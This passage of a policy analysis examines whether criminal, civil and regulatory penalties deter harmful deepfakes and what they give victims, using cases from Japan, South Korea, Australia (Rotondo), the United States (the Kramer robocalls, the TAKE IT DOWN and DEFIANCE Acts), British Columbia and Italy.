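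In Japan, the crime of insult, unlike defamation, requires no allegation of fact. It could in principle apply to a degrading deepfake labeled as fake, which is hard to prosecute as defamation. But it can also apply to mockery of a politician, and opponents of the bill feared that the police would use it against critics of the government.

Parliament responded by adding a requirement to the law that, after three years, the government examine with outside experts whether the new penalties dealt adequately with online abuse and whether they unduly restricted freedom of expression. The first question is close to whether the law deters, but counting prosecutions is not enough to answer it. The reform extended the time limit for prosecuting insult from one year to three, so prosecutors could bring more cases even if people posted as much abuse as before. The longer limit may also deter more than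 the prison term does, because tracing an anonymous account can easily take a year.

The effect of the penalties would be difficult to isolate even with a good measure of online abuse. Kimura's death had already made many people more aware of the harm. In October 2022, three months after the penalties rose, Japan also introduced a simpler civil procedure for identifying anonymous posters. If abuse fell afterwards, the greater risk of being sued might explain the fall just as well as the greater risk of prison.

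### Did the offenders think about the law?

Offenders' own accounts also offer evidence of whether the law deters them. Cho, the Seoul officer, said that many young suspects "did not realize it was a serious offense" and had treated the images as entertainment to share with friends. Suspects have an obvious reason to tell the police this. But the police had made a similar observation after a crackdown in 2021, when teenagers made up 69 per cent of the 94 people they caught. The Asia Business Daily's *94 Arrested for Illegal Production and Distribution of 'Deepfake' Synthetic Content* quotes an official who thought that young people saw the crime as a joke or wrongly believed that they would go unpunished. If both officers are right, many teenagers still do not know the penalties, despite years of arrests and a heavily publicised change in the law.

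Research interviews with people who made sexualized deepfakes also suggest this. For *Sexualized Deepfake Abuse*, Flynn and colleagues (2025) interviewed only a small number of them, in Australia, and found that they tended to play down the harm. Some presented what they did as a joke or stressed how easy the tools were to use, and some had won praise from friends for the results. They also saw little threat of consequences, and a longer maximum sentence can hardly influence people who do not expect to be sentenced at all.

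Some Korean suspects are right not to expect prison because they are under 14, the age of criminal responsibility. They made up 72 of the 669 teenagers caught in the first seven months of the crackdown. In July 2026 police sent four boys from one middle school to prosecutors and four others, who were under 14, to a juvenile court for allegedly making and sharing fakes of ten girls at the school, according to Seoul Shinmun's (서울신문) *같은 학교 여학생 사진으로 음란물 제작…중학생 8명 송치* (2026).

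Schools can impose sanctions much faster than courts can. The Asia Business Daily's *Teenager Referred to Prosecutors for Producing and Distributing Deepfake Sexual Crime Content* describes a high school student accused of making deepfakes of three classmates in May 2026. By late July, when the police had only just passed the case to prosecutors, a school committee had reportedly ordered him to move to another school. Other pupils would notice his absence and would probably learn more from it than from a court sentence a year later.

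Ignorance of the law does not explain every case. *Police officer arrested over AI-generated sexual deepfakes* (Jung, 2026) reports that a serving officer in Seoul allegedly spent more than two years making more than 400 explicit fakes of people he knew. If the allegation is true, he began before the 2024 amendment and continued after it, although he had good reason to know the law. He may have thought nobody would find out.

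Interviews and arrests share a bias, however, because they cover only people whom the law failed to deter. A student who thought about making a fake of a classmate but decided not to risk a criminal record would appear in neither. To find such people, researchers would have to ask students who had not offended, preferably before and after a change in the law, whether they had ever been tempted.

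## Do civil penalties and damages work against individual makers?

South Korea, England and Japan have relied mainly on prosecution to discourage harmful fakes. Australia and the United States have also tried to make individual makers pay, but two well-documented cases suggest that collecting the money is difficult. Anthony Rotondo, who posted sexual deepfakes of six people in Australia, owes A$368,500 in penalties and fines. Steve Kramer, an American political consultant who sent voters a fake recording of President Joe Biden's voice, owes just over $6 million. Kramer has refused to pay, and there appears to be no published report that Rotondo has paid anything.

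### Australia's civil penalty scheme

Australia's Online Safety Act 2021 forbids anyone to post, or threaten to post, an intimate image of another person online without that person's consent. The rule applies if either person ordinarily lives in Australia, so someone abroad can break it. Victims can complain to the eSafety Commissioner without knowing who posted the image.

The Commissioner can then send the poster a removal notice, which normally allows 24 hours to take all reasonable steps to get the image taken down. The Commissioner can also issue a remedial direction ordering the poster to delete copies and not post any more. eSafety's *Compliance and Enforcement Policy* (2024) lists the options for dealing with people who ignore these orders, which are formal warnings, enforceable undertakings, injunctions, infringement notices and civil penalty orders. An infringement notice requires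 the recipient to pay a fixed sum without a court hearing.

The maximum civil penalty for each contravention was A$111,000 in 2022 and rose to A$156,500 by late 2023. Each day of failing to comply with a removal notice counts as a new contravention. But a court cannot impose a civil penalty on someone already convicted of a crime for substantially the same conduct. According to the Commissioner, the Rotondo case was the first civil penalty case under the Act.

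### From the first notice to the arrest

Rotondo, who lived in the Philippines, posted six deepfakes of four people between 15 November 2022 and 7 March 2023. On 5 May eSafety emailed him a removal notice and a remedial direction. In a reply that evening, which Longbottom quotes, he wrote that he was not an Australian resident and that the notice "means nothing to me", and told eSafety to "get an arrest warrant if you think you are right".

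Two days later he posted another deepfake, and by 27 May he had posted six more, of two people who were not in the earlier ones. He later admitted that some were retaliation against people involved in issuing the notice. The case includes no images from the two months before the notice, so the notice seems to have provoked him, though he may have posted images in those months that nobody complained about.

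On 23 May eSafety sent him two infringement notices for A$3,300 each. He asked whether it had the right person. When eSafety said it did, he sent a link to his four deepfakes of the latest victim, and he didn't pay.

In September he turned to other victims. InDaily Queensland's *Mum speaks out after deepfake nudes sent to prestigious school* (2026) reports that he altered public photographs of pupils and staff at a Queensland school, and of models in a fashion show, into nude or sexualised images and emailed them to several schools and the show's organisers. Four months earlier, eSafety had told him in writing that posting such images without consent was against the law.

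eSafety was able to act when Rotondo flew to Australia on holiday on 10 October. The federal police told the regulator where he was, and it sued him nine days later. The next day a judge ordered him to remove the images, post no more and keep the court papers confidential. According to the Federal Court of Australia's *eSafety Commissioner v Rotondo (No 3)* (2023), on 26 October he emailed the papers, including a confidential list of the people in the images, to eSafety and 49 other addresses, some of which seemed to belong to news organisations. He also attached deepfakes of other people.

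Justice Roger Derrington suspected that only responsible behaviour by many media outlets had kept the names from spreading widely. The lawsuit gave Rotondo a new way to expose the victims, who had complained to get the images taken down.

On 27 October the Federal Court ordered a warrant for his arrest for contempt (disobeying a court order). Queensland police arrested him that day on separate state charges. Both federal judges called these charges unrelated to the eSafety case, but they also concerned deepfakes. According to The New Daily's *accused deep faker in court* (2023), detectives had received a complaint that someone had sent a Brisbane school fake images of its students and teachers.

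About a week after his arrest, Rotondo gave eSafety his login details and consent, and its investigators removed the 12 images. The first had been online for almost a year. Longbottom accepted that the images would probably never have come down without his help. Derrington doubted that he would have been so helpful if he had still been free and perhaps overseas.

The arrest worked within days, after two notices, two demands for money and an injunction had failed for almost six months. This is some evidence for criminal enforcement, but it doesn't show that the threat of prison deters. Rotondo was already in custody when he cooperated, and he knew that helping might reduce his punishment for contempt. The criminal law also hadn't stopped him from emailing the schools, which a jury later found to be a crime. The police could stop him because he had come to Australia.

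### The fine for contempt

In December 2023 Derrington fined Rotondo A$5,000 for leaving the images online, A$10,000 for emailing new ones and A$10,000 for sending out the confidential papers. He also had to pay eSafety's legal costs for the contempt proceedings. The judge wrote that such deliberate defiance might justify prison in some cases, but courts use prison for contempt only as a last resort. Rotondo had admitted what he did and helped remove the images, and there was no evidence that he had disobeyed a court before.

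Contempt gives civil courts a sanction that works on people with no money. A judge can tell a defendant to obey an order or go to jail, as in the experiment on unpaid fines that Nagin describes. In Rotondo's case, the order to remove the images no longer needed enforcing, so jail could only have punished him or warned others. But the court fined him, even though he had ignored earlier demands for money.

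### How the court reached A$343,500

The penalty for the original contraventions came in September 2025, almost two and a half years after the first notice. The table shows how Longbottom divided it.

| Contravention | Maximum | Penalty | Share of maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five posts in 2022 | A$111,000 each | A$15,000 each | 14% |
| One post in March 2023 | A$137,500 | A$18,500 | 13% |
| Six posts in May 2023, after the notice | A$137,500 each | A$35,000 each | 25% |
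| Ignoring the removal notice for 175 days | A$26.3 million | A$20,000 | 0.08% |
| Ignoring the remedial direction for 175 days | A$26.3 million | A$20,000 | 0.08% |

Australian judges set civil penalties by weighing all the circumstances together, not by a formula, but the pattern is fairly clear. The March 2023 post drew a higher penalty than the earlier ones because the government had raised the maximum. The May posts drew about double that because Rotondo knew the rule by then and deliberately defied it.

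Longbottom treated each failure to comply as a single course of conduct because a separate penalty for every day could have been oppressive. The penalty for ignoring the removal notice works out at about A$114 a day, as does the penalty for ignoring the direction. Anyone who expects similar treatment has little financial reason to comply with a notice after missing the deadline, even though the Act's daily maximum seems designed to provide one.

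The Commissioner had asked for A$400,000 to A$450,000, after a 20 per cent discount for cooperation and a 50 per cent discount to keep the total in proportion to the conduct as a whole. Rotondo was representing himself, so the court had appointed an independent lawyer to assist it. The lawyer thought a penalty of that size could deter strongly but might be oppressive, depending on what Rotondo could afford.

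### The court's reasons for expecting deterrence

Longbottom relied on earlier cases which held that a civil penalty should deter both the wrongdoer and other people, and should be too high to treat as a cost of doing business but no higher than deterrence requires. Under those cases, general deterrence carries more weight when a contravention is hard to detect, which is close to Shavell's argument for raising the sanction when most offenders escape. Longbottom refused to set a higher penalty on the Commissioner's argument that general deterrence mattered more because this was the first case of its kind, since its novelty has no bearing on how to dissuade other people.

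McGlynn, the Commissioner's expert witness, described an industry that had grown up around making, requesting and distributing sexual deepfakes. In her opinion, people may be less likely to take part if they know it is unlawful, can lead to sanctions and is likely to be punished. On this basis, Longbottom accepted that the penalty had to send a message.

McGlynn has studied image-based abuse for many years, and her view fits the research on crime. But that research supports making punishment likely more than making it large. People can learn from news of an A$343,500 penalty that posting deepfakes is unlawful, but the news doesn't make anyone more likely to be caught. Some readers may conclude that the risk is low if they learn that the regulator relied on the offender taking a holiday in Australia.

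Rotondo told the court, without offering evidence, that he had "no money" and "no capacity whatsoever to pay any penalty". The Commissioner did not address the claim. Longbottom accepted that Rotondo was not well off and took this into account, which may partly explain why the penalty was at least A$56,500 below the range the Commissioner wanted. If Rotondo could not pay any penalty, the reduction made no difference to him.

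Information Age's *Deepfake creator jailed over sexualised images* (2026) mentions the creator's contempt fine and civil penalty in its account of his later criminal sentence, but does not mention any payment. The government may still recover some of the money, because collecting a debt can take years.

Companies can behave very differently from individuals under the same Act. X Corp, which owns the social network X, agreed to a penalty of A$650,000 for failing to fully answer a notice about child sexual exploitation material, according to eSafety's *X Corp penalised after failing to fully comply with transparency notice*. X Corp does business in Australia and has assets that a court can reach. But its penalty was less than twice Rotondo's and is small for a company of its size, so X Corp's agreement is not evidence that the penalty would deter it.

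### Rotondo's prosecution

The criminal case took longer than the civil one. Rotondo's trial began in August 2026, almost three years after his arrest. 1News' *Brisbane man allegedly made sexual AI schoolgirl pics for 'fun'* (2026) reports that, according to the prosecutor, he told police nobody could stop the spread of deepfakes despite Australia's new laws. He also told them he was at a stage of life where "I really don't care". Penalties of any kind are unlikely to do much to deter someone who means that.

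The jury convicted Rotondo of 11 counts of stalking, five of distributing intimate images and one of distributing child exploitation material, which involved a picture of a 13-year-old girl. All 17 counts arose from two emails. Rotondo argued that he should have faced only two charges and that his conduct was not a crime at the time. Judge John Allen told him that his lack of remorse and insight meant the court had to consider other means of deterrence. InDaily Queensland reports that Allen also found the images less depraved than much of the material in such cases.

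Allen sentenced Rotondo to two years in prison, which he had already served while awaiting trial, although he remained in custody on other charges. The sentence therefore added no prison time, and most of his punishment came before the jury's verdict.

A conviction does not always lead to prison. William Yeates was the first person prosecuted under the federal deepfake offences that Australia introduced in 2024. He had turned a teenager's graduation photograph into pornography, and The Queenslander's *‘Degrading’: deepfake porn offender spared time in jail* (2026) reports that he will not have to serve time.

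### The fake Biden calls

Steve Kramer's fake misled voters more than it harmed any one identifiable person. On 21 January 2024, two days before New Hampshire's presidential primary, thousands of people in the state received an automated call in what sounded like Biden's voice. It advised them to save their vote for the November general election, although people who vote in a primary can still vote in November.

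The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates American phone companies, describes Kramer's method in its *Forfeiture Order* (2024). Kramer wrote the script and paid an acquaintance, a street magician, $150 to produce the recording with an online AI tool. A company called Voice Broadcasting made 9,581 calls for him using Life Corporation's services and equipment, and the phone company Lingo Telecom put some of them onto the telephone network. On Kramer's instructions, the calls displayed the phone number of a local Democrat who was running a campaign for Biden.

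Investigators traced the calls back through Lingo, Life and Voice Broadcasting to Kramer. By the end of February he had given them an interview and admitted arranging the calls. He then faced a criminal trial, a federal fine and a private lawsuit, and the companies also faced claims.

| Proceeding | Defendant | Result |
|---|---|---|
| State prosecution | Kramer | Acquitted on all 22 counts |
| Federal fine | Kramer | $6 million, which he refused to pay |
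| Voters' lawsuit | Kramer | $22,500 and a ban on repeating the conduct; he refused to pay |
| Federal settlement | Lingo Telecom | Agreed to pay $1 million |
| Voters' lawsuit | Voice Broadcasting and Life | Agreed to take steps against similar calls |

### Why the jury acquitted him

New Hampshire charged Kramer with 11 felony counts of voter suppression and 11 counts of impersonating a candidate, according to New Hampshire Public Radio's *Political operative who admitted to creating fake Biden robocalls found not guilty*. A jury acquitted him on all counts in June 2025.

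The state easily showed who was responsible because Kramer admitted it. He argued that the voter suppression law did not apply because the primary was a meaningless straw poll. The national Democratic Party had moved New Hampshire from its usual place in the calendar, and Biden had not put his name on the ballot. Biden still won as a write-in candidate, and the party seated the state's delegates at its convention. Kramer also testified that he had meant to warn people about the dangers of AI and called it "my one good deed this year".

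Juries do not give reasons, so nobody can be sure which argument persuaded them, or whether both did. But the case shows that a confession is not enough to convict if the conduct may fall outside the offence. Japanese prosecutors face a similar problem when they use defamation law against deepfakes that buyers know are fake.

### Why the fine did not depend on the fake voice

The federal fine was based on a different law, which forbids callers to display misleading caller identification with intent to defraud or cause harm. Kramer displayed another person's number, so he would have broken this law even if he had hired an impressionist to record the message, although the FCC treats a cloned voice as further evidence of bad intent. A rule about phone numbers also avoids the free speech objections that have led courts to strike down some laws against election deepfakes.

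The FCC proposed the $6 million fine in May 2024. Kramer confirmed receiving the notice but did not answer the allegations, and the agency imposed the full amount in September. The agency did not have to persuade a jury, so he could owe the fine and still be acquitted at his criminal trial.

The fine is 40,000 times what he paid for the recording and comes to about $626 a call. If he had expected to pay it, it would surely have outweighed whatever he hoped to gain. But the FCC cannot collect the money itself, so the Justice Department would have to sue him for it.

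### Three voters' damages

The League of Women Voters, a voting rights group, and three New Hampshire voters sued in March 2024 under state law and federal laws on voter intimidation and automated calls. The court refused an early injunction because it saw no danger of irreparable harm to the claimants and thought the request was too vague.

Kramer did not appear in court, so in November 2025 the judge entered a default judgment against him, ordered him to pay each voter $7,500, and banned him from doing the same thing anywhere in the country. AP's *Political consultant defies court order in lawsuit over AI robocalls* quotes him as saying, "I never responded to them because I was already acquitted on 22 counts," but an acquittal does not protect someone from a civil claim.

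A default judgment is only weak evidence that civil cases are easier to win. Kramer did not repeat in civil court the arguments he had made to the jury, so the judge never had to weigh them. The lower civil standard of proof may not have mattered much, because the parties disagreed only about whether the law covered what he had done.

The damages were also small compared with the number of calls. If every call had led to an award of $7,500, Kramer would have owed about $72 million. Few voters would sue over one misleading call, and these three were supported by an organisation and its lawyers. Lawsuits are therefore a poor way to make the maker of a political fake pay for all the harm it causes, even if he has the money.

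The ban may matter more than the money. If Kramer breaks it, the court can punish him for contempt, including by jailing him. But the ban came too late for the November 2024 presidential election, because the judgment took another year.

When AP reported his refusal, he had not paid the federal fine either. The claimants' lawyers planned to explore further action if he didn't pay the voters. He did not say that he lacked the money, so he may be unwilling rather than unable to pay. A creditor can ask a court to seize an unwilling debtor's assets, but the creditor must find them, and the process may cost more than the $22,500 at stake.

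### Why the companies settled

Lingo agreed to its $1 million settlement in August 2024, and the voters then dropped their claim against it. Voice Broadcasting and Life tried and failed to have the voters' case dismissed, then agreed, with the court's approval, to adopt a plan for preventing similar misleading calls.

These companies had more to lose than Kramer by ignoring a court. A phone company has customers and equipment, and it must keep dealing with its regulator. Kramer could ignore the FCC's fine until the government tried to collect it. The settlements may also prevent more fakes than a payment from Kramer would, because companies that check their customers' calls can stop people who have never been taken to court.

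Kramer ignored demands for money, but he appeared and testified at his criminal trial, where he risked decades in prison. A defendant who skips a criminal trial can expect the police to come for him, whereas one who skips a civil case may only receive another letter. The threat of prison made Kramer respond, but the prosecution ended without a penalty.

### Finding, proving and collecting

The theory of deterrence usually treats the chance of a sanction as one number. For a financial sanction, the average amount that an offender pays is

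sum ordered × share found × share held liable × share collected

If any of the three shares is zero, ordering fakers to pay more does not raise their expected cost. In the earlier invented example, victims could identify one faker in 20, and civil courts found 90 per cent of those liable. If each liable faker owes 50,000 and pays in full, the expected cost to a faker is 2,250. If victims can collect only a fifth of what courts award, it falls to 450, less than the 500 that posting the fake is worth to Tom.

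Unlike civil penalties and damages, a prison sentence does not have to be collected, but the state still has to find and convict the offender. Kramer was prosecuted but not convicted. The Australian police could not arrest Rotondo while he was abroad. eSafety could at least send him notices, but his replies suggest that being able to contact him did not give it power over him.

Collection failed, or has not yet succeeded, in both cases. However, the two cases are a poor guide to how often collection fails, because two defiant men with unusual motives do not represent everyone who makes a fake. Neither seems to have acted mainly for money. Rotondo told the police he made deepfakes for fun, and Kramer said he wanted attention for a cause. A person who sells fakes, or a student with savings and a career ahead of him, might obey a regulator's first letter. Such a case would probably never reach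 a court or a newspaper.

We can learn even less from the cases about how many makers can be found, because a court can only hear a case against someone whom the victim or the authorities have identified. Rotondo answered eSafety's emails, and a chain of business records led to Kramer. An anonymous user who leaves no such trail would not appear in a study of judgments.

Neither case can show whether other people became less likely to make harmful fakes. A fall in Australian complaints after the Rotondo penalty would be as ambiguous as the fall in Korean arrests. Rotondo's failure to pay would not prove that the penalty had no effect on others, because many people will have heard about the A$343,500 and assumed that he had to pay it.

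Researchers could test that possibility by telling one group about the penalty, telling a second about the penalty and that no payment has been reported, and telling a third neither fact. They could then ask each group how likely someone who posted a sexual deepfake would be to face consequences. If the second group gave a much lower figure than the first, governments would have a reason to spend more on collecting penalties before raising them.

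## What do victims get from each kind of law?

Victims get none of the money from the penalties that offenders like Rotondo owe to governments, and the pictures might still be online even if every penalty were paid. Victims seem to want removal most, and a legal duty on platforms is the fastest way to get it. The police can usually find out who made a picture more easily than the victim can. Victims get money mainly by suing for damages, and only if the maker can pay.

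### What victims ask for

The requests victims make when they seek help are one sign of what they want. In 2023, 8,983 people went to South Korea's support centre for digital sexual violence, which deals with secret filming as well as deepfakes, according to Monash Lens' *The paradox of digital safety*. Nearly three-quarters were women under 30. The centre handled about 250,000 requests, or roughly 28 per person, and most were for deleting images. These figures could exaggerate how much victims as a whole care about deletion, because people who mainly want an arrest may go to the police instead. But most victims of image-based sexual abuse never report it to the police, according to *An AI-Based Approach to Early Reporting and Justice Initiation* (2026), a pilot study.

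Victims can still want the images removed years later. Survivors often worry that family, friends or employers will one day find them through a search, according to the office of Martin Heinrich, a US senator who supports giving victims a right to sue.

A victim may also want to know who made the picture, to be compensated for the harm, and to keep her name out of the news. She may want to decide whether a case goes ahead, or to have a court declare publicly that the picture is fake. She may not be able to afford a lawyer.

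Victims' remedies vary by jurisdiction and type of law. The American TAKE IT DOWN Act requires platforms to remove pictures. In British Columbia, Canada, an online tribunal can order removal and award damages. The DEFIANCE Act, an American bill, would let victims of sexual deepfakes sue the people who make and share them. In Italy, a victim can claim damages inside a criminal trial.

| What the victim needs | TAKE IT DOWN Act's removal duty | British Columbia's tribunal | DEFIANCE Act | Italian criminal trial |
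|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast removal | Within 48 hours of a valid request | No fixed deadline | Only after she sues | No fixed deadline |
| The maker's identity | No help | No help, but she can get an order without it | She has to find him | Police investigate |
| Money | None | Up to C$75,000 | US$150,000 or US$250,000, if he can pay | Whatever the court awards, if he can pay |
| Low legal cost | Free | Removal claims are free | A lawyer, whose fees he may have to pay | The state investigates, but she needs a lawyer |
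| Anonymity | The platform learns her name | Automatic ban on publishing her name | A court may let her use a pseudonym | Hearings are usually public |
| Control | She makes the request; a regulator decides on penalties | She brings the claim | She brings the claim | She can complain, but prosecutors and judges run the case |
| Public vindication | None | Little, because most decisions stay private | A judgment | A conviction |

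### An experiment with 50 fake nudes

Until recently, a victim who wanted an American platform to remove a fake nude had two main options. She could report it under the platform's own rules on non-consensual nudity, or she could claim that it infringed her copyright. *Reporting Non-Consensual Intimate Media* (Qiwei, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) tested both options on the social network X by uploading 50 AI-generated nude images and reporting half of them each way. Within three weeks, X removed all 25 images reported under copyright law and none of the 25 reported under its nudity policy.

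The likely reason is that only the copyright reports had legal consequences. The Digital Millennium Copyright Act shields a platform from paying damages for its users' infringements only if it promptly removes material after a valid notice. X's nudity policy was the company's own rule, so ignoring a report did not expose it to the same risk. The experiment covered one platform and can't exclude other explanations, such as a better-staffed copyright team. Still, the difference is far too large to be chance, and it fits the economic argument that the threat of damages works well on companies with assets.

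Copyright is a poor substitute for a law about consent. Qiwei, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *A Law of One's Own*, call it one of the most powerful tools for getting intimate images removed, but point out that Congress designed it for copyright holders. If Anna took the selfie that Tom altered, she probably owns the copyright. If a friend took it, the friend probably does, and Anna would need the friend's help. A copyright notice must also include contact details, which the platform may pass on to the person who posted the picture. A victim hiding from a former partner could reasonably decide not to send one.

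### The 48-hour duty

The TAKE IT DOWN Act now gives legal force to reports about consent as well. Since 19 May 2026, platforms have had to remove an intimate image, real or fake, and its duplicates within 48 hours of a valid request. Orrick's *Nonconsensual Intimate Images Online* (2026), a law firm's summary, explains that the duty broadly covers websites, apps and online services where users can post their own material. Platforms that don't comply face a civil penalty of up to $53,088 per violation. If X had ignored 25 valid requests under this law, as it ignored the 25 nudity reports in the experiment, the maximum penalty would have been about $1.3 million.

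Anna's request must include her signature, enough information for the platform to find the picture, a short statement that she did not consent to it, and a way to contact her. She does not have to know that Tom made the picture, hire a lawyer or persuade a judge, so this route requires less of her than any other in the table.

Anna can't sue the platform under the Act if it ignores her removal request. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the American consumer protection agency, decides whether to take action, and any penalty goes to the government. The FTC (2026) has opened a website for complaints about platforms and suggests that platforms give each removal request a number and send updates. The number would help her prove when the 48 hours began.

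The FTC has also written to 12 companies that offer nudification tools, warning that they appear to be breaking the law because victims have no way to request the removal of images from their platforms. A company could fix this by adding a request form, but the removal duty would not stop it from selling fake nudes.

Journalists at Indicator reviewed the reporting forms of 16 apps and platforms three times in the week before the duty took effect. Victims need a form, but X had a way to report non-consensual nudity in 2024 and still left the reported images up. Repeating Qiwei and colleagues' experiment would test the new law by showing whether X now removes images reported as non-consensual as readily as it removed those reported under copyright law.

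The demands on X's reporting system have grown since 2024. In articles listed in *@Grok Put Her in a Bunny Suit* (2026), a study of sexual deepfakes on X, Reuters reported that Grok, the company's own chatbot, had flooded the network with sexualised pictures of women and minors. X limited some image generation after a backlash.

Even when a platform obeys the law, the victim must do much of the work. She has to find the picture and send a request to every site that has it. The platform must look for identical copies, but a cropped or edited version may need a new request. *Mapping the Burden*, a white paper from Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, describes reporting systems as opaque, inconsistent and burdensome for survivors. The removal duty also excludes email, so it would not have helped the pupils whose altered photographs Rotondo sent to schools.

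A public support service can take over some of this work, as the centre in South Korea does, but victims then depend on the service and the regulator behind it. According to Monash Lens, South Korea's media regulator temporarily shut down in mid-2024 during a political deadlock, and more than 12,000 illegal sexual images awaited removal for several months. In April 2025 the government opened a national centre that operates 24 hours a day and uses AI to help find and remove material.

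### What the American offences add

The criminal provisions of the TAKE IT DOWN Act took effect in May 2025, a year before the removal duty. For a fake of an adult, a prosecutor has to prove that the defendant knowingly published it without the person's consent and either meant to cause harm or did. The offence doesn't apply if the content is a matter of public concern, or if the person had voluntarily exposed the same thing in public or for commercial purposes.

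A reasonable person must also be unable to tell the fake from a real image. If Tom covers the picture with a large "AI-generated" label, he might therefore escape the American offence, though not the English one. He also commits no offence under the Act if he makes the picture and keeps it to himself.

A prosecution can get Anna the poster's identity and restitution, which a removal request can't. Investigators can use the state's powers to find out who posted the picture, and a court that convicts him must order him to pay for losses such as therapy or missed work. As with damages, though, Tom may have no money. Anna would also have to wait for a prosecutor to take the case and win it, so she would do better to go straight to the platform to get the picture removed.

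### Suing under the DEFIANCE Act

American federal law lets people sue someone who shares real intimate images of them without consent, but not someone who shares a fake, according to *Victory! Senate Passes DEFIANCE Act to Combat Sexual Deepfakes*, a statement by the National Center on Sexual Exploitation, a campaign group. The DEFIANCE Act would close this gap by letting victims sue people who knowingly produce or distribute a sexual deepfake, who solicit and receive one, or who possess one intending to distribute it, according to *Ocasio-Cortez, Lee Join House Members and Advocates* (2026), a press release from Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez's office. The victim could therefore sue both Tom and the friend who asked him for the picture.

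According to Terms.Law's *DEFIANCE Act*, a victim could choose a fixed sum of $150,000, or $250,000 in aggravated cases, instead of proving her losses. This would help because much of the harm is hard to measure in money. Anna can produce a bill for therapy, but she probably can't prove that an employer rejected her because of a picture he never mentioned. The defendant could also have to pay her lawyer's fees.

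If Tom has only 10,000 dollars, though, both Anna's award and her lawyer's fees have to come out of it. A lawyer who expects this may refuse the case unless Anna pays in advance. The bill would not make platforms liable, so she could not sue a richer company that only hosted the picture.

The long time limit may partly solve this problem. Riverfront Times' *The Senate Passed a Deepfake Bill in January* reports that victims would have ten years to sue. A student with no money at 20 may have a good salary at 28, so Anna could wait to sue until he could pay damages. By then, though, she might not want to return to the subject, and the evidence of who posted the picture might have disappeared.

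Anna would also have to find the maker herself. An American claimant can sue an unnamed defendant and ask the court to order a platform to reveal who holds an account, but this takes time and a lawyer, and the account details may not identify the maker. The bill is much more useful against a known classmate or former partner than against an anonymous stranger.

The Senate passed the bill unanimously on 13 January 2026. The House of Representatives then held it without sending it to a committee, according to *DEFIANCE Act of 2025* on wtfvote.us, a site that tracks legislation. The House's own version had been in its Judiciary Committee since May 2025, and six months after the Senate's vote the House had still not voted. Any bill that Congress has not passed when its term ends in early January 2027 lapses, and its supporters have to reintroduce it.

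### British Columbia's online tribunal

In British Columbia, victims can seek both removal and damages through one cheap procedure. The province's Intimate Images Protection Act, in force since January 2024, covers altered images as well as real ones. Victims apply to the Civil Resolution Tribunal, which decides cases online and issues orders that have the force of court orders. The tribunal's public guide, *Intimate Images*, explains the procedure.

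If Anna lived there, she would start with a free, anonymous online questionnaire that leads to the right form. She would upload the picture or, if she didn't have it, other evidence such as screenshots or a statement from someone who had seen it. She could ask for a man or a woman to decide her case. She could agree a code phrase with the tribunal so that nobody who overheard a call would learn what it was about.

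Anna could apply for a removal order without naming anyone. If she did name Tom, he could see her evidence, including the picture, and respond to it. A case manager would help her prepare the file, and a tribunal member would then decide, usually without an in-person hearing. The member could order Tom to delete the picture, a platform to remove it and a search engine to stop listing it. The tribunal could not act if Tom had kept the picture but had neither shared it nor threatened to.

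Removal claims are free, but a claim for damages involves a fee. If Tom or the platform did not take part in the case, Anna has to deliver the tribunal's order to them herself. The tribunal does not check whether they obey. If they don't, she can ask it for a penalty of up to C$500 a day for a person or C$5,000 a day for a company, with limits of C$10,000 and C$100,000 for each penalty order. The money goes to the provincial government.

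The published awards are small. CTV News' *B.C. man awarded $5,000 in damages* covers the first, which went to a man whose nearly nude picture from a flirtatious private exchange appeared on an anonymous account. But according to a decision by the Civil Resolution Tribunal, C$5,000 was then the most it could award, including punitive damages. The claimant in the tribunal's *IB v. AZ* (2025) also asked for C$5,000. The limit is now C$75,000, so the early awards are a poor guide to what a victim might receive today.

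To protect applicants, the tribunal does not normally publish its decisions on removal orders. This privacy is valuable to victims, but it prevents outsiders from using the decisions to work out how often applicants succeed or how long they wait. The tribunal gives removal claims priority but does not promise a date.

### The image that X blocked only in Canada

One dispute did become public, because it led to the tribunal's first penalty against an internet platform. The applicant, identified as TR in the Civil Resolution Tribunal's *Re X Corp* (2025), is a transgender woman. CP24 (2025) reported that the image showed her head on a masculine body. TR filed her case in 2025 and the tribunal ordered the image's removal that March, so the order took less than three months.

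X received the order by mid-April and quickly blocked the image in Canada. One account kept posting it. TR kept reporting the posts, and X blocked them in Canada one by one until at least June. The order achieved more than the nudity reports in the 2024 experiment, which achieved nothing in three weeks. But people in other countries could still see the image, as could anyone in Canada who used a virtual private network to appear to be abroad.

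X argued that a Canadian province has no power over what people see outside it. The tribunal member, Eric Regehr, had no authority to decide constitutional questions, so he had to presume the law was valid. He found that X had deliberately done less than a clear order required, and he imposed the maximum penalty of C$100,000.

The limit is low for a company like X, which disobeyed the order for 92 days. At C$5,000 a day, that would come to C$460,000. A company that pays the full daily rate reaches the limit after 20 days, and then has no financial reason to comply until the victim applies for another penalty.

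TR received none of the C$100,000. She represented herself against a company with a lawyer, had trouble serving the papers on X, and waited almost five months for the penalty decision. She asked for compensation for her time, but the tribunal awards that only in extraordinary circumstances. Regehr also found that her written arguments, which she had drafted with AI, contained an invented quotation from a real case, and wrote that this was reason enough to refuse her request. The tribunal is free to use and designed for people without lawyers, but a dispute with a large platform can still depend on a legal argument that they struggle to make.

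X then asked a court to review the decision (CANTECH Law, *X challenges global 'blocking order'*, 2025). The B.C. government condemned the challenge in a statement (2025). If X wins, victims may be able to get a picture blocked only in Canada. The European Parliamentary Research Service expects the same limit for Denmark's proposed right.

### Damages in Giorgia Meloni's criminal case

Criminal law gave Meloni a police investigation that a private claimant would have struggled to carry out. In 2020, when she was a member of parliament, she complained to the police that someone had put her face on the bodies of pornographic actresses. According to ANSA (2024), the Italian news agency, the videos stayed on an American pornography site for several months and people around the world watched them millions of times. The police traced the account through its IP address and username, searched a home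 in Sassari that a man shared with his father, and seized their phones.

Prosecutors charged both men with defamation, and Meloni joined the case as a civil party. This status lets a victim take part in the trial through her own lawyer. If the court convicts, it can award damages itself or leave a civil court to set the amount.

Meloni later raised her claim for damages from 100,000 to 150,000 euros, according to L'Unione Sarda's *Sassari, trial for fake sex videos of Prime Minister Meloni*. She intends to give any money to work against violence against women. Her testimony, by video link from Rome, suggests that she cared more about public vindication than compensation. She said she had complained because she worked against such violence and "must set an example", according to L'Unione Sarda's *Hard video with Giorgia Meloni's face, the prime minister*.

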